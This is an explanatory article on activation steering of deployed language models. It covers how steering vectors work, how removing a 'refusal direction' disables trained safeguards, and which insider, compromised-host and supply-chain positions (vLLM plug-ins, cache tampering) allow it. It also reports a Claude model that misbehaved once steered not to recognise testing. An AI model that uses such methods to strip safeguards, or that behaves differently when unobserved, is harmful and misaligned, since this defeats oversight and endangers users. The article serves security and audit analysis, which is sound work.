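# Who can steer a deployed language model from the inside: access, insiders, compromised hosts and supply chains

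## What does activation steering change in a running model?

Activation steering changes how a large language model behaves by editing the numbers the model computes while it produces an answer. It does not alter the stored model or require special wording in the prompt. The edit usually adds one fixed list of numbers, called a steering vector, to the model's internal state at a chosen point in the calculation.

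Researchers first used such edits to learn what a network's internal numbers represent. *From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to image generators and to a 2017 experiment in which fixing a single unit's value shifted the sentiment of generated text. Since 2023, researchers have increasingly used the technique to change language models' tone, truthfulness, tendency to flatter and readiness to refuse.

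Unlike prompting, activation steering requires access to the model's computation while it runs. The developer that trained the model has this access on its own servers, as does a hosting company that runs the model for others, or anyone who runs a downloaded model on their own machine. A customer who only sends and receives text over the internet does not have it.

### One run of a language model

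A language model processes text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. Each run takes all the tokens so far and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) concisely describes the steps in a transformer, the design behind most current chat models.

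The run begins by turning each token into a vector, a list of numbers that is usually thousands of entries long. This is the starting value of the residual stream at that token's position. The stream then passes through a stack of layers, and each layer adds to it twice. The attention part reads the stream at this position and at all earlier ones and adds its result, which is how information travels from earlier words to later ones. A second part, a small network known by the initials MLP, reads the current position alone and adds a result of its own. With xᵢ for the stream at position i, one layer does this:

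x̃ᵢ = xᵢ + Attention(x₁, …, xᵢ)

new xᵢ = x̃ᵢ + MLP(x̃ᵢ)

Each layer adds to the stream instead of overwriting it, so a change at one layer carries forward to all later layers unless one of them cancels it.

After the last layer, the model multiplies the stream at the final position by a stored vector for each token in the vocabulary, which gives each token a score. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. The server software picks a token, appends it to the text and starts the next run, so a reply of 300 tokens takes about 300 runs.

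A model's weights are numbers set during training and stored in a file. The server loads them once and uses the same weights for every customer's requests. Activations are the numbers the model computes afresh for each request by applying its weights to the text, and normally nobody stores them. People usually steer a model by changing its residual stream, which consists of activations.

### Adding a vector

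Write h for the residual stream at some layer and position. Steering replaces it with

h′ = h + αv

where v is the steering vector and α, a single number, sets the strength. Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *When is Your LLM Steerable?*, spell out what this does to a run. Every layer computes as usual except one, whose output receives the extra αv, and the layers above it continue from the altered values. The addition happens again at each generation step, so it bears on every token of the reply.

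The commonest way to obtain v is the difference in means. Someone collects texts that show a behaviour and texts that do not, runs the model on both sets, records h at the same layer each time, averages within each set and subtracts:

v = (mean h over texts that show the behaviour) − (mean h over texts that do not)

Features common to both sets, such as ordinary grammar, largely cancel, and the remainder points from the second set towards the first. Fan and colleagues used 50 synthetic texts of each kind. The method assumes that a concept corresponds at least roughly to a direction in the space of activations, which is called the linear representation hypothesis. Ostermann and colleagues need approximately linear structure only to be common and stable enough for such edits to work, and do not claim that the hypothesis holds everywhere.

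*Steer Like the LLM* (2026) mentions a second standard source of v, the weight vector of a probe, which is a simple classifier that predicts from the activations whether the behaviour is present. *Evaluating feature steering* (2024), an experiment by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, used directions from dictionary learning, which breaks the residual stream down into many interpretable "features" without hand-labelled examples. The edit again added a constant along one direction.

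A toy model with a residual stream of only two numbers shows the arithmetic. Suppose that at the final position h = (1, 0.5), and that the vocabulary has two tokens. The model reads the score for "yes" with the vector (1, 0) and the score for "no" with (0, 2):

- "yes": 1 × 1 + 0 × 0.5 = 1
- "no": 0 × 1 + 2 × 0.5 = 1

The scores are equal, so "yes" has probability 0.50. Suppose h averages (2, 0.5) over texts that express agreement and (1, 0.5) over texts that do not. The difference in means is v = (1, 0). With α = 2, the steered state is (1, 0.5) + 2 × (1, 0) = (3, 0.5). The score for "yes" rises to 3 while the score for "no" stays at 1, so the probability of "yes" rises to e³ / (e³ + e¹) ≈ 0.88. With α = −2, it would instead fall from 0.50 to 0.12.

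The direction matters as much as the strength. If the vector had been (1, 0.5), the same α would have given (3, 1.5), both scores would have risen to 3, and the probability would have stayed at 0.50 despite the larger edit. In a real model, the output vectors overlap in thousands of dimensions and more layers usually come between the edit and the scores, so people can't work out the effect from the vector this way and have to test it.

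Fan and colleagues did so on a large scale, with 150 concepts, 50 prompts and about 1.4 million steered answers from three small open models. Depending on the model and on how they had obtained v, between 11 and 23 percent of attempts succeeded, meaning that the answer both expressed the concept and responded coherently to the prompt. When α was too low, the concept did not appear, and when it was too high, the answer became incoherent, in one example turning into a string of emojis. The attempts covered a wide range of α values, many of them poor choices, so these rates understate what someone can achieve by tuning α for one purpose. The same α can also have very different effects with different vectors. On two of the three models, vectors from probes needed roughly twenty times the α of difference-in-means vectors for a comparable effect.

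### Removing a direction

The other common form of steering takes something out. If r̂ is a direction of length one, then r̂ᵀh measures how far h extends along it, and

h′ = h − (r̂ᵀh) r̂

leaves h with no component in that direction. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) uses both forms on one vector, adding it to some questions and removing it on others. The practical difference is that addition shifts every state by the same amount, while removal subtracts however much of the direction is there. In the toy model, removing (1, 0) from (1, 0.5) leaves (0, 0.5). The scores become 0 and 1, and the probability of "yes" drops to 0.27.

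Arditi and colleagues supplied the best-known example, the refusal direction. Developers train chat models to decline harmful requests, and the team studied how the activations carry that behaviour. For each of 13 open chat models, with 1.8 to 72 billion weights, they computed the difference between the mean activations on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, at every layer and at several token positions near the end of the prompt. They then used a separate validation set to pick the one vector that worked best.

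Removing the direction at every layer and position sharply reduced refusals on 100 harmful test instructions, nearly all of which the unmodified models had refused. Adding it at a single layer increased refusals on 100 harmless instructions. One model, asked for three benefits of yoga, refused on the grounds that yoga might be dangerous. Together, these results support the view that the direction helps cause refusal rather than merely accompanying it.

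Later work has found that refusal involves more than a single direction. *Minionese* (2026) reviews two of these studies. Wollschläger and colleagues (2025) found whole families of directions that can each control refusal, and Zhao and colleagues (2025) separated a direction for harmfulness from a direction for refusal, so the activations may still mark a request as harmful after the model has stopped refusing it. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computed directions for 11 kinds of refusal and found them geometrically distinct, yet steering along any of them led to much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing too much. A single direction therefore doesn't fully explain refusal, but steering along one is still an effective way to control it. Someone who can edit the activations can weaken this trained safeguard with one vector, which is a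 tiny fraction of the size of the weights.

### Four ways to change behaviour

Steering is an alternative to three more familiar methods. Prompting changes the input text, including the system prompt that an operator attaches to every input. Fine-tuning trains the model further on new examples, which changes its weights. Someone can also calculate a change to the weights and apply it directly, without further training.

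| Method | What it alters | When | What remains afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | The input text | At each request | Nothing in the model; the text may survive in logs |
| Fine-tuning | The weights, through further training | Before the model serves requests | New weights, which act on every later request |
| Editing weights | Chosen weights, by direct calculation | Usually before the server loads them | An altered weight file |
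| Steering | The activations | During each run | Nothing in the weights; the code or setting that adds the vector stays until someone removes it |

Ostermann and colleagues compare a model to a landscape through which each run traces a path. Fine-tuning reshapes the landscape, prompting moves the starting point, and steering deflects the path along the way. These categories overlap. Some forms of fine-tuning train a small detachable module and leave the original weights unchanged. Prompting also changes activations, since they depend on the text, and *Steer Like the LLM* treats it as a kind of steering whose strength varies from token to token. But a prompt acts through the model's own layers from the beginning, while a steering vector is inserted from outside.

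A weight edit can have the same effect as steering on one request and a different effect on another. In the toy model, an edit could change the vector that reads the score for "yes" from (1, 0) to (3, 0). For h = (1, 0.5), the score becomes 3, as it does with steering. But for a request that gives h = (0, 0.5), steering with 2 × (1, 0) raises the probability of "yes" from 0.27 to 0.73, while the edited weights leave it at 0.27. Some weight edits do match a run-time change on every request. Arditi and colleagues derived a permanent edit that is mathematically equivalent to removing a direction at run time.

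The public has had one chance to talk to an openly steered commercial model. In May 2024, Anthropic put a version of Claude 3 Sonnet online for 24 hours with the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge turned up. According to Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude*, when asked how to spend ten dollars, the model recommended driving across the bridge and paying the toll. The company stressed that it had not asked the model to play a part, added a system prompt or fine-tuned it. Visitors knew the model was altered because they chose it by clicking a logo, but the technique doesn't require telling users.

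Steering is not generally the best of the four methods. In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared 23 methods, including prompting and fine-tuning, on two open models and scored both success and unintended damage. No steering method expressed the target concept more strongly than the best prompting method without also doing more damage overall. An operator who wants a friendlier assistant may well do better with a paragraph of instructions. The advantages of steering are that the operator can adjust its strength continuously and switch it on and off easily. Ostermann and colleagues note that this ease of switching complicates attribution and accountability in deployed systems. If someone steered a model for one hour and then stopped, comparing the weight files from before and after would show no difference.

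### What "white-box" and "runtime" mean

Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, call steering a white-box technique. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) defined this software-testing term for AI audits in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*. White-box access is full access to the system, including its weights and activations and the ability to fine-tune it. Black-box access allows an auditor to send inputs and study the outputs. Some forms of access fall between the two, such as access to the probabilities of output tokens.

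The meaning of "white-box access" varies with the purpose. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), written for investigators of AI incidents, includes access to the training data and training pipeline. It uses "grey-box" for a business that deploys another company's model and has the logs and system prompts but not the weights. For steering, the relevant part of white-box access is the ability to read or change weights or activations.

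"Runtime" describes when a change takes place, while "white-box" describes what a person must be able to reach to make it. A prompt acts at run time and needs only black-box access. An edit to a weight file needs white-box access, but it can happen weeks before the model answers anyone. Steering needs white-box access and acts at run time. Someone who steals a copy of the weights has white-box access to that copy and can steer it on their own hardware, but the theft alone gives them no influence over the answers that the original host's customers receive. To change those answers, the thief would also need runtime access, which is the ability to run or configure code in the process that computes them.

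Steering a model does not require having a copy of its weights. Casper and colleagues describe "de facto white-box" access, where an auditor can indirectly run arbitrary processes on a system but cannot copy its parameters. In their classification, this access permits attacks on a model's internal states, which queries alone do not. Security measures that only prevent theft of the weights protect the developer's property, but someone with access to the serving process could still alter activations.

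### Three routes to unauthorised access

Developers and hosts normally have this kind of access. Someone they have not authorised to change a model's behaviour could get it in three main ways.

An insider misuses legitimate access that comes with a job. Job titles are a poor guide to what an insider can access. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on AI agents, describes an insider with direct access to configuration, prompts, secrets or document collections. *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (2026) describes one who may read and manipulate training or operational data. Either insider could do harm through text or data without having access to the model's activations. To steer the model, an insider would need permissions that extend to the serving process.

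In a provider compromise, an outsider breaks into the company that runs the model and gains some of that company's access. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026) lists this as a threat in which the served model is changed or replaced upstream of the customer's software. This can happen even when nothing is wrong with the customer's systems.

A supply-chain attack begins earlier, when someone tampers with a component that the victim later installs, such as a software library, plug-in, steering vector or model file. *Your Model Is Leaking* (2026) assumes this kind of attacker, whose compromised extension can read and modify the residual stream but cannot alter the weights. It excludes closed services that give no such access. All these descriptions show where an attack would be feasible, but not how often anyone has used such a position to steer a deployed model.

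## Can a text prompt produce the same internal state?

Prompts change a model's activations, as steering does, but Mishra and colleagues argue that almost certainly no prompt, even a long and strange one, can reproduce a steered state exactly. If such prompts existed, an API customer could in principle do anything a host can do with a steering vector, without access to the server, and every demonstration of steering would also be evidence about what customers can do. The result concerns exact equality between internal states, which is a much stricter condition than getting the same answer.

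### Prompts as scattered points

In *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks*, Jiang and Haghtalab (2025) call a function surjective when every possible output has at least one input that produces it. Doubling is surjective on the real numbers, because every real number is the double of some real number, but not on the whole numbers, because no whole number doubles to 7.

Here the input is a prompt, and the output is the residual stream at some layer and token position. A model accepts only so many tokens at once, so the number of possible prompts is finite. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (2025) gives that number as V + V² + … + Vᴷ for a vocabulary of V tokens and a limit of K tokens. Because the values in the residual stream can vary continuously, prompts reach only separate points in the space of possible states and leave almost all of it unreached. Mishra and colleagues call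 the unreached regions holes.

This alone doesn't settle the question, because steering adds a chosen vector to a state that a prompt produced. The result is not a random point in the space, so one still has to show that no other prompt produces it.

Mishra and colleagues build on an earlier proof by Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*. A function is injective if different inputs never share an output. The proof fixes two different prompts and treats the squared distance between their final-position states as a function of the model's weights. This function is real-analytic because a transformer consists of additions, multiplications, exponentials and similar smooth operations. Near every point, a real-analytic function equals its own Taylor series. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume,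 much as a curve drawn on paper has no area. Nikolaou and colleagues rule out the first case by constructing weights that give the two prompts different states. Randomly drawn initial weights therefore have probability zero of giving the two prompts the same state. The team also proved that a finite number of ordinary training steps does not change this.

They also looked for exceptions among 100,000 sampled prompts (about 5 billion pairs) and found no two with the same final-position state in any model they tested.

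### Three results about steering vectors

Mishra and colleagues replace one of the two natural states in this argument with a steered one. Writing s and s′ for the two prompts, they study

g = ‖(natural state from s′) − (steered state from s)‖²

where steering adds αv at every token position. A prompt reproduces the steered state exactly when g = 0.

The proof begins with a steering vector v drawn at random. The function g is real-analytic in the weights and the vector together. Without steering (v = 0), g is the distance that Nikolaou and colleagues had already shown is not identically zero. The probability is therefore zero that the steered state equals the other prompt's state at any pair of positions.

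Nobody steers with random vectors in practice. A difference-of-means vector comes from the same weights that produce the states it shifts, and that dependence could conceivably produce matches. But the vector is one average of activations minus another, so it is itself a real-analytic function of the weights, and the same argument works if some setting of the weights gives no match. The team constructs such a setting for each way the comparison can differ: in the position, in the current token, or only in an earlier token. For the last case, they use a single attention head that carries information forward from the first place where the prompts disagree.

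This construction assumes that the texts used to compute the vector vary in length and that no position holds the same token in every text of a set. The team considers both assumptions true of all practical sets. Strictly speaking, chat models violate the second, because their software wraps every user's text in the same template. At least part of the proof looks repairable, since a token common to both sets cancels in the subtraction.

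Finally, someone could force a match by recording the model's state at one token in each of two prompts and using the difference as the steering vector. Adding that vector to the first state produces the second exactly. Mishra and colleagues prove that the match almost surely fails at the next token, where the same vector would have to equal the difference between two new states. For a prompt to match a whole steered reply, this probability-zero coincidence would have to happen at every later token.

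"Almost surely" refers here to the random draw of a model's initial weights. The result covers nearly all models that someone could train but doesn't prove the claim for any particular one, although Mishra and colleagues know of no exception.

Jiang and Haghtalab proved that transformers are almost always surjective, meaning that every possible output has an input that produces it, when the input may be any vectors and not only those that stand for vocabulary tokens. As a demonstration, they had GPT-2, a model from 2019, produce a 37-word sentence from a 2025 newspaper article by feeding it suitable input vectors. They note that their theorems do not directly apply to text prompts. Their result is compatible with the previous one, though it sounds like the opposite. Doubling can produce any real number, but it can't produce an odd number if the input has to be whole. Similarly, a customer's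 prompts can't produce some internal states because they have to be built out of tokens.

### Searching for a matching prompt

No one can try every prompt, so experiments can only support the theorem by failing to find one that produces the same internal state as steering. Mishra and colleagues steered three small open models, from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with about half a billion to one billion weights each. They used two vectors, one that suppresses refusal and one that gives answers an "evil" persona, with ten prompts for each.

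Their main tool was SipIt, an algorithm by Nikolaou and colleagues that recovers a prompt from its activations. It tries vocabulary tokens at the first position until one reproduces the recorded state, keeps that token and moves to the next position. Nikolaou and colleagues had used it on GPT-2 to recover 100 prompts of 20 tokens each without an error, in about 28 seconds per prompt on average. (Anyone who stores a model's activations is in effect storing its users' text.)

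Mishra and colleagues recovered the original prompts from unsteered activations on all three models. With steered activations, the search failed at the first token for every prompt and model. When they accepted the nearest token at each position anyway, they usually recovered the original prompt, and the model answered it as it would without steering. Steering had moved the internal state away from the one the original prompt produced, but not towards the state of any other prompt.

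This search is narrow because it assumes that the matching prompt is as long as the original and has only one candidate state per vocabulary token at the first position. Another test therefore used longer prompts, with up to 64 examples of a model complying with harmful requests before the test question. Such prompts can weaken refusal, as the steering vector does. On the Llama model, the prompts with 32 and 64 examples did get past refusal, but they produced activations further from the steered ones than a prompt with no examples did. The distance grew as the prompts succeeded more often.

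The distance did not shrink on Qwen or Gemma either, but the team describes its rise there as "rather flat", and the success rates followed different patterns. Only one model, with a billion weights, therefore shows the clear trend. The baseline also had no added text. A long run of harmless examples would shift the activations too, so without that control one can't tell how much of the extra distance has to do with refusal.

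In a smaller test, the team showed the Llama model a steered answer and told it to copy the answer out. The model copied it word for word, but its activations at those words still differed from the steered ones. Copying gives a customer nothing new, since the answer was already in the prompt, but the test shows that matching text doesn't guarantee a matching internal state.

### One text attack and one vector

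Mishra and colleagues then compared what the two kinds of access achieve. They put 572 harmful requests to seven open models, first unaltered, then with a simple text attack, then with steering against refusal. One model was a version of Llama-3-8B trained with latent adversarial training, in which developers perturb a model's activations so that it learns to behave safely despite the changes.

| Model | Complied, no attack | Complied, text attack | Complied, steering |
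|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 3.8% | 92.8% | 99.0% |
| Llama-3-8B with latent adversarial training | 0% | 0% | 91.0% |
| Five other models | 16.1–55.9% | 77.4–99.7% | 98.0–100% |

The hardened model resisted the text attack every time, but steering succeeded in 91 percent of cases, even though the model's training had targeted this general kind of disturbance. For this model and this attack, success with a vector did not predict success with text.

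The team counted an answer as compliant if it contained none of a list of stock refusal phrases, so vague or useless answers counted too. That may be why some models appear to comply with half of the harmful requests when nobody is attacking them. The 0 percent came from a single text attack, and a different one might have done better. On the six ordinary models, text worked nearly as well as steering, apart from one Gemma model at 77 percent, so those models were still vulnerable to text attacks, whatever the theorem implies about their internal states.

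### The same behaviour from a different state

The theorem is easy to overread because exact equality is a demanding standard. The proof also covers a vector a billion times shorter than the one that suppresses refusal. In the toy model from the previous section, adding (0.000001, 0) to the state (1, 0.5) raises the probability of "yes" from 0.5 to 0.50000025. Under the theorem, the resulting state is as unreachable as any other, but no customer could notice the difference. Because the theorem applies equally to a harmless nudge and to one that removes a safeguard, it doesn't show that a prompt can't produce the behaviour of a strongly steered model.

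Different states can also give the same output. In the toy model, the steered state (3, 0.5) gave scores of 3 and 1. The state (2, 0) gives scores of 2 and 0, and therefore the same probability of "yes". A prompt that led to (2, 0) would match the steered behaviour without reaching the steered state. This can happen far more easily in real models, because a whole region of states makes the same token the most likely one.

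For customers, it matters whether a prompt can get close enough to the steered state, a question Mishra and colleagues leave to future work. In *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation*, a bachelor's thesis at ETH Zürich, Akar (2026) looked for text that produces activations close to the steered ones. For a vector that makes a model answer in German, the text reproduced the effect almost perfectly and carried over well to other prompts and models. The match was weaker for a vector against refusal. The text scored high on avoiding refusal phrases but only partly succeeded on a stricter measure of whether the answers were harmful. Finding such text required access to the model's internals, but using it did not.

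German is an easy case, since a customer can ask for it. Still, the thesis shows that the effect does not require an exact match, and the refusal result suggests that how much an inexact match matters depends on the behaviour. That result is also a reason to distrust counts of refusal phrases, which the 572-request comparison relies on.

Steering can also approximate the activations that a prompt produces. In *Steer Like the LLM*, several steering methods learned to do this, but some of them learned vectors with little in common, even at layers where the resulting activations stayed close to the prompt's.

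### Limited precision

The proof also treats activations as real numbers with unlimited precision, but computers store them in a fixed number of bits. With 16-bit numbers, a small enough addition is lost to rounding, so the steered state is identical to the one the prompt produced.

Limited precision undermines the counting argument too. If a model's residual stream has 2,048 numbers of 16 bits each, it can take at most 2^32768 values at one position. With a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, about the size of Llama-3.1-8B's, there are 128,256ⁿ prompts of n tokens, or about 2^(16.97n). At 1,931 tokens there are still fewer prompts than states, but at 1,932 tokens there are about 45,000 prompts for every possible state. Some prompts must then share a state at their last position, so the map from prompts to states cannot literally be injective for long prompts on such a machine.

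Even if prompts outnumber the possible states at one position, they may not reach the steered states, because many prompts might produce the same small share of states. Counting then can't prove that a given steered state is out of reach, but it doesn't identify a prompt that reaches one either. Matching a whole reply is much harder than matching one position. Over 300 positions, prompts would need to be about 579,000 tokens long before they outnumbered the possible sequences of states.

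Nikolaou and colleagues note that collisions can arise from quantization, which stores numbers in fewer bits to save memory. They found none when they stored the weights of several models in 8 or 4 bits, and the smallest distances between states grew. The theorem about steering does not cover quantization either, though Mishra and colleagues also found no match on a Llama model with 4-bit weights. These tests could easily miss rare collisions, because any sample is a tiny fraction of all possible prompts.

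### Steering as a change of belief

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, take the view that prompting and steering are two means to one end. In their account, a model's output depends on how probable it treats some concept as being, for instance that it should answer as a narcissist would. They call this probability a belief. Examples in the prompt add evidence for the concept, while steering shifts the prior, which is the probability before any evidence. In Bayesian reasoning these two contributions add up when one works with the logarithm of the odds. With N for the number of examples and α again for the strength of steering, their formula is

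log odds = b + aα + γN^β

The constant b reflects the model's starting belief, and a and γ measure how strongly steering and examples, respectively, affect it. The exponent β is below 1, so each additional example has less effect than the one before.

The formula implies that a steering vector can replace some of the examples in a prompt. With the invented values b = −4, a = 1, γ = 1 and β = 0.5, the log odds reach zero after 16 examples without steering, but after only 4 with steering at α = 2. Zero is the point where the concept becomes more likely than not, and near it a few more examples or a slightly stronger vector can change the behaviour abruptly.

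Bigelow and colleagues tested this mainly on Llama-3.1-8B, with five sets of 1,000 yes-or-no questions about traits such as psychopathy and moral nihilism. They varied the steering strength and included up to 128 examples in the prompt. Predictions for steering strengths not used in the fitting had a correlation of 0.98 with the model's actual probabilities, and predicted crossover points had a correlation of 0.97 with the observed ones.

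The fit is impressive but has limits. The researchers mostly studied choices between two answers and built their vectors with a single method, the difference in means. The pattern broke down with very large vectors, and steering had no clear effect on some models. The formula also describes average behaviour better than individual answers. Most importantly, the researchers picked traits that they expected examples to bring out almost completely, so the results can't show that text can substitute for steering in general.

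Mishra and colleagues call this account a useful abstraction but deny that the two methods are equivalent inside the model. The findings don't conflict, because Bigelow and colleagues fitted their formula to the probabilities of answers, and it can fit those well even if prompting and steering produce different activations. The probabilities matter more to someone worried about what a chatbot will tell its users. For the traits in this study, enough text in the prompt could change them as a steering vector did.

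*What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) found that the gap between steering and prompting varied by task. Steering scored 90.8 on expressing personality traits, and prompting the same kind of model scored 87.9. When the task was to imitate public figures, prompting scored 89.1 and steering only 51.4. The study's explanation is that a vector can strengthen a disposition the model already has but is poor at supplying knowledge. A customer who can only write prompts can therefore sometimes get behaviour that a simple steering vector does not produce.

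### White-box results as evidence about API customers

Steering a model into harmful behaviour shows that people who can edit its activations can produce that behaviour. It doesn't show whether API customers, who control only the text and a few other settings, can produce it with text. The non-surjectivity theorem doesn't show that they can't, because they need only the behaviour, not the exact internal state. Only tests with text can answer the question, so Mishra and colleagues recommend reporting text attacks and steering as separate results.

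A white-box result can still suggest where to aim those tests. Mishra and colleagues report that a Claude model gave almost no unsafe answers in Anthropic's standard safety tests, but gave more after the company used steering to suppress its recognition that it was being tested. In one trial, 8 percent of cases showed misaligned behaviour. Customers can't apply this steering, but their ordinary requests may not look like a test, so the same weakness could appear without it. More realistic tests would show whether it does.

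A model that withstands a text attack, as the Llama model with latent adversarial training did, may still have no protection against internal steering by its host, an insider with runtime access or anyone who has downloaded its weights.

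## What must someone control to steer a model on a production server?

To steer a model on a production server, someone must run code in the process that computes the model's layers, or change the settings of steering code that already runs there. On a personal computer, one program runs the whole model, so whoever starts it has this control. A hosting company splits the work among several programs and often several machines, and most of these programs never handle activations.

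### The path of a request

Most tools for steering a model on a server work with vLLM, a popular open-source serving engine that lets one loaded model answer many users at once. A request usually first reaches a gateway, which checks the customer's identity and usage limits. AER Labs' *Understanding High Throughput LLM Inference Systems* describes the next steps. The engine turns the text into tokens, validates the request and sets limits such as the maximum length of the answer. A scheduler then groups requests into batches, and a cache manager assigns memory to them. The model's layers run in worker processes, typically one for each GPU, the processor that does most of the arithmetic.

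The worker first computes activations for all the prompt's tokens, either together or in a few large pieces. At each layer, attention computes two vectors from each token's state, a key and a value. When the model processes a later token, it compares that token's query, another vector, with the earlier keys to determine how much of each earlier value to add to the stream. The keys and values of past tokens don't change, so the worker stores them in a key-value cache. During generation, each run computes activations only for the newest token and reads the earlier keys and values from the cache.

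Many requests begin with the same text, such as a system prompt. The engine can keep the cached keys and values for that text and reuse them for later requests that start with it. vLLM now does this by default.

| Stage | What it handles | Can someone change activations here? | What they need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway and API server | Text and request settings | Only if a steering tool accepts vectors as a setting | Control of the web-facing software |
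| Scheduler | Tokens, batches and memory assignments | Not directly | Control of the engine process |
| Reading the prompt | Activations of every prompt token | Yes | Code in the worker process |
| Generating the answer | Activations of the newest token | Yes, at every step | Code in the worker process |
| Key-value cache | Stored keys and values of past tokens | Yes | Code in the worker process, or possibly access to cache transfers |

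Some hosts read prompts on one machine and generate answers on another, so they send the cache over a network. vLLM's *Security* guide warns that traffic between machines is insecure by default and should run on an isolated network. Someone inside that network might tamper with a cache without running any code in a worker. Red Hat's *CVE-2025-47277* notice describes a flaw that exposed caches in one older configuration.

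### Reading weights, writing weights and running code

Someone with read access to the weights can copy the model, and someone with write access can replace or edit the weight file, which changes the model's behaviour once a server loads the new version. Neither is enough to alter activations on the live server, which requires runtime access. A host can grant all three separately. For example, a backup system has to read the weights and a release system has to write them, but neither needs to run anything inside the serving process.

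Runtime access also gives someone some of the other powers. The worker process holds the weights in GPU memory, so code in that process can read or overwrite the loaded copy, even if the account has no permission to change the file on disk.

Permission to install software can amount to runtime access. vLLM's *Plugin System* defines plug-ins as user-registered code that vLLM executes, and every process vLLM creates loads them before it starts work. For most types of plug-in, vLLM loads all those it finds installed unless the operator has set a list of permitted ones. Anyone who can add a package to the server's software may therefore get code into the workers at the next restart. The code also has to reach the right process. According to vLLM, developers who try to patch the scheduler from outside often fail because it runs in its own process.

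Once steering code is installed, a person may need much less control over the server to use it. The *vLLM-lens* page on PyPI, the main public catalogue of Python packages, describes a plug-in that registers itself when installed and then accepts steering vectors in web requests. Anyone who can send such requests to the engine can steer the model without writing server code. The host decides who can do this, since its gateway can remove the field containing the vectors from customers' requests.

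### Making the vector elsewhere

Making a steering vector requires activations from the same model, but they need not come from the live server. *vLLM Hook v1* (Ko, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes an IBM plug-in with three steps for using it. The operator first analyzes the model outside vLLM to find which internal states matter, then writes the results to a configuration file, and finally applies that file to the deployed model. Anyone can do the first step at home if the model's weights are open, but with a closed model they need a copy of the weights or time on a machine that runs them.

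The vector itself is tiny. A residual stream of 4,096 numbers is typical for a model with 8 billion weights. At 16 bits, or 2 bytes, per number:

vector: 4,096 × 2 bytes = 8,192 bytes, or about 8 kilobytes

weights: 8,000,000,000 × 2 bytes = 16 gigabytes

The weights are about two million times larger than a single steering vector. *Fine-Grained Activation Steering* (2026) measured a 9-billion-weight model at 18 gigabytes of GPU memory, or two bytes per weight. At two bytes per number, a separate vector for every layer of a 70-billion-weight model with 80 layers and 8,192 numbers per state would total only 1.3 megabytes. Monitoring a host for large outgoing transfers, as a guard against theft of the weights, would not detect an incoming file of this size.

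A steering vector can stop working when the developer updates the model. If the new version's residual stream has a different width, the vector can't be added to it. If the developer has only trained the same model further, the addition still works, but the direction that controls the behaviour may have rotated. After a rotation by an angle θ, the old vector keeps a fraction cos θ of its length along the new direction, which is 87 percent at 30 degrees and 50 percent at 60 degrees. Doubling the strength α makes up for the loss at 60 degrees, but the part of the edit perpendicular to the new direction is then 1.7 times as long as the original vector and may disturb other behaviour.

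How far a real update rotates a steering direction has to be tested on both versions. Fan and colleagues found that steering is sensitive to its strength, so even a moderate rotation could spoil a carefully tuned setting, though they did not test updates. Ko and colleagues treat each configuration file as specific to one model. Someone with a copy of the new version can recompute the vector, but without a copy they would have to try the old vector on the live server.

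### Compiled execution

Researchers usually steer with a hook, which is code attached to a layer that can read or change its output during a run. Fast serving engines often bypass hooks, as *OrigaMI* (Blum, Silberstein and David, 2026) explains. A run consists of many small GPU operations, and having the CPU start each one takes time. The engine therefore records the whole sequence once, as a CUDA graph, and replays it with fixed sizes and memory addresses. The CPU takes no part in the replay, so a hook's Python code does not run.

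*Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability for LLM Inference* (Yu, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) describes a second limit. Standard hooks expose only the inputs and outputs of a whole module, such as an attention block, not the values computed inside it. This matters less for ordinary steering, which edits the stream between modules.

A host can run the engine without the recording, in what engineers call eager mode, and accept slower answers. Otherwise, the edit has to go in before the engine makes the recording, so that every replay includes it. vLLM Hook does this by default. It adds a component to vLLM's GPU workers that changes the output of chosen layers. The configuration file sets the steering method, layers, strength and location of the vector, and an individual request can override all of these. Ko and colleagues designed the tool so that a host could correct a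 fault or adapt a model without taking it out of service. They call the slowdown small but give no figure.

OrigaMI, Blum and colleagues' system, also puts its edits into the recording and can then switch each one on or off in microseconds. Without such a switch, turning an edit on or off while keeping the fast mode requires restarting the engine. A restart took 28 seconds for an 8-billion-weight model and 60 seconds for larger ones. During that time the server answered no requests, and requests in progress lost their caches.

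### Models split across processors

Large models do not fit on one GPU. In tensor parallelism, the most common way to split them, each GPU holds a slice of every layer's weights and computes part of the result. The GPUs then add their parts together, so each has the same residual stream. A steering tool has to make the same edit on all of them, or their copies of the stream will differ. OrigaMI applies each switch on every GPU for this reason. A host can also place different layers on different machines, and then an edit at one layer only has to be made on the machine that holds that layer.

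Desai, Huang and Zhu (2026), in *Distributed Interpretability and Control for Large Language Models*, steered models of 4 to 70 billion weights split across four GPUs. They wrapped chosen layers in code that adds the vector to the attention output, and left the weights unchanged. On multiple-choice questions about traits such as power-seeking, the models' answers shifted steadily as α increased.

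The team shows that steering is possible on a split model, but has only weak evidence for its claim that this causes no loss of speed. The 41-fold speed-up it reports is over a slow research tool for reading activations, not over ordinary serving, and the caption of its speed comparison across models still contains an instruction to replace dummy values.

### Batches that mix several users

Engines also combine different customers' requests in a single run. Suppose a batch contains a new request with a 500-token prompt and two older requests that are each generating one token. The worker processes a table of 502 rows, with one full residual-stream vector for each token. Code that adds a steering vector to the whole table steers the responses to all three requests. To steer only one of the older requests, the code has to find that request's row, which can change position with every run.

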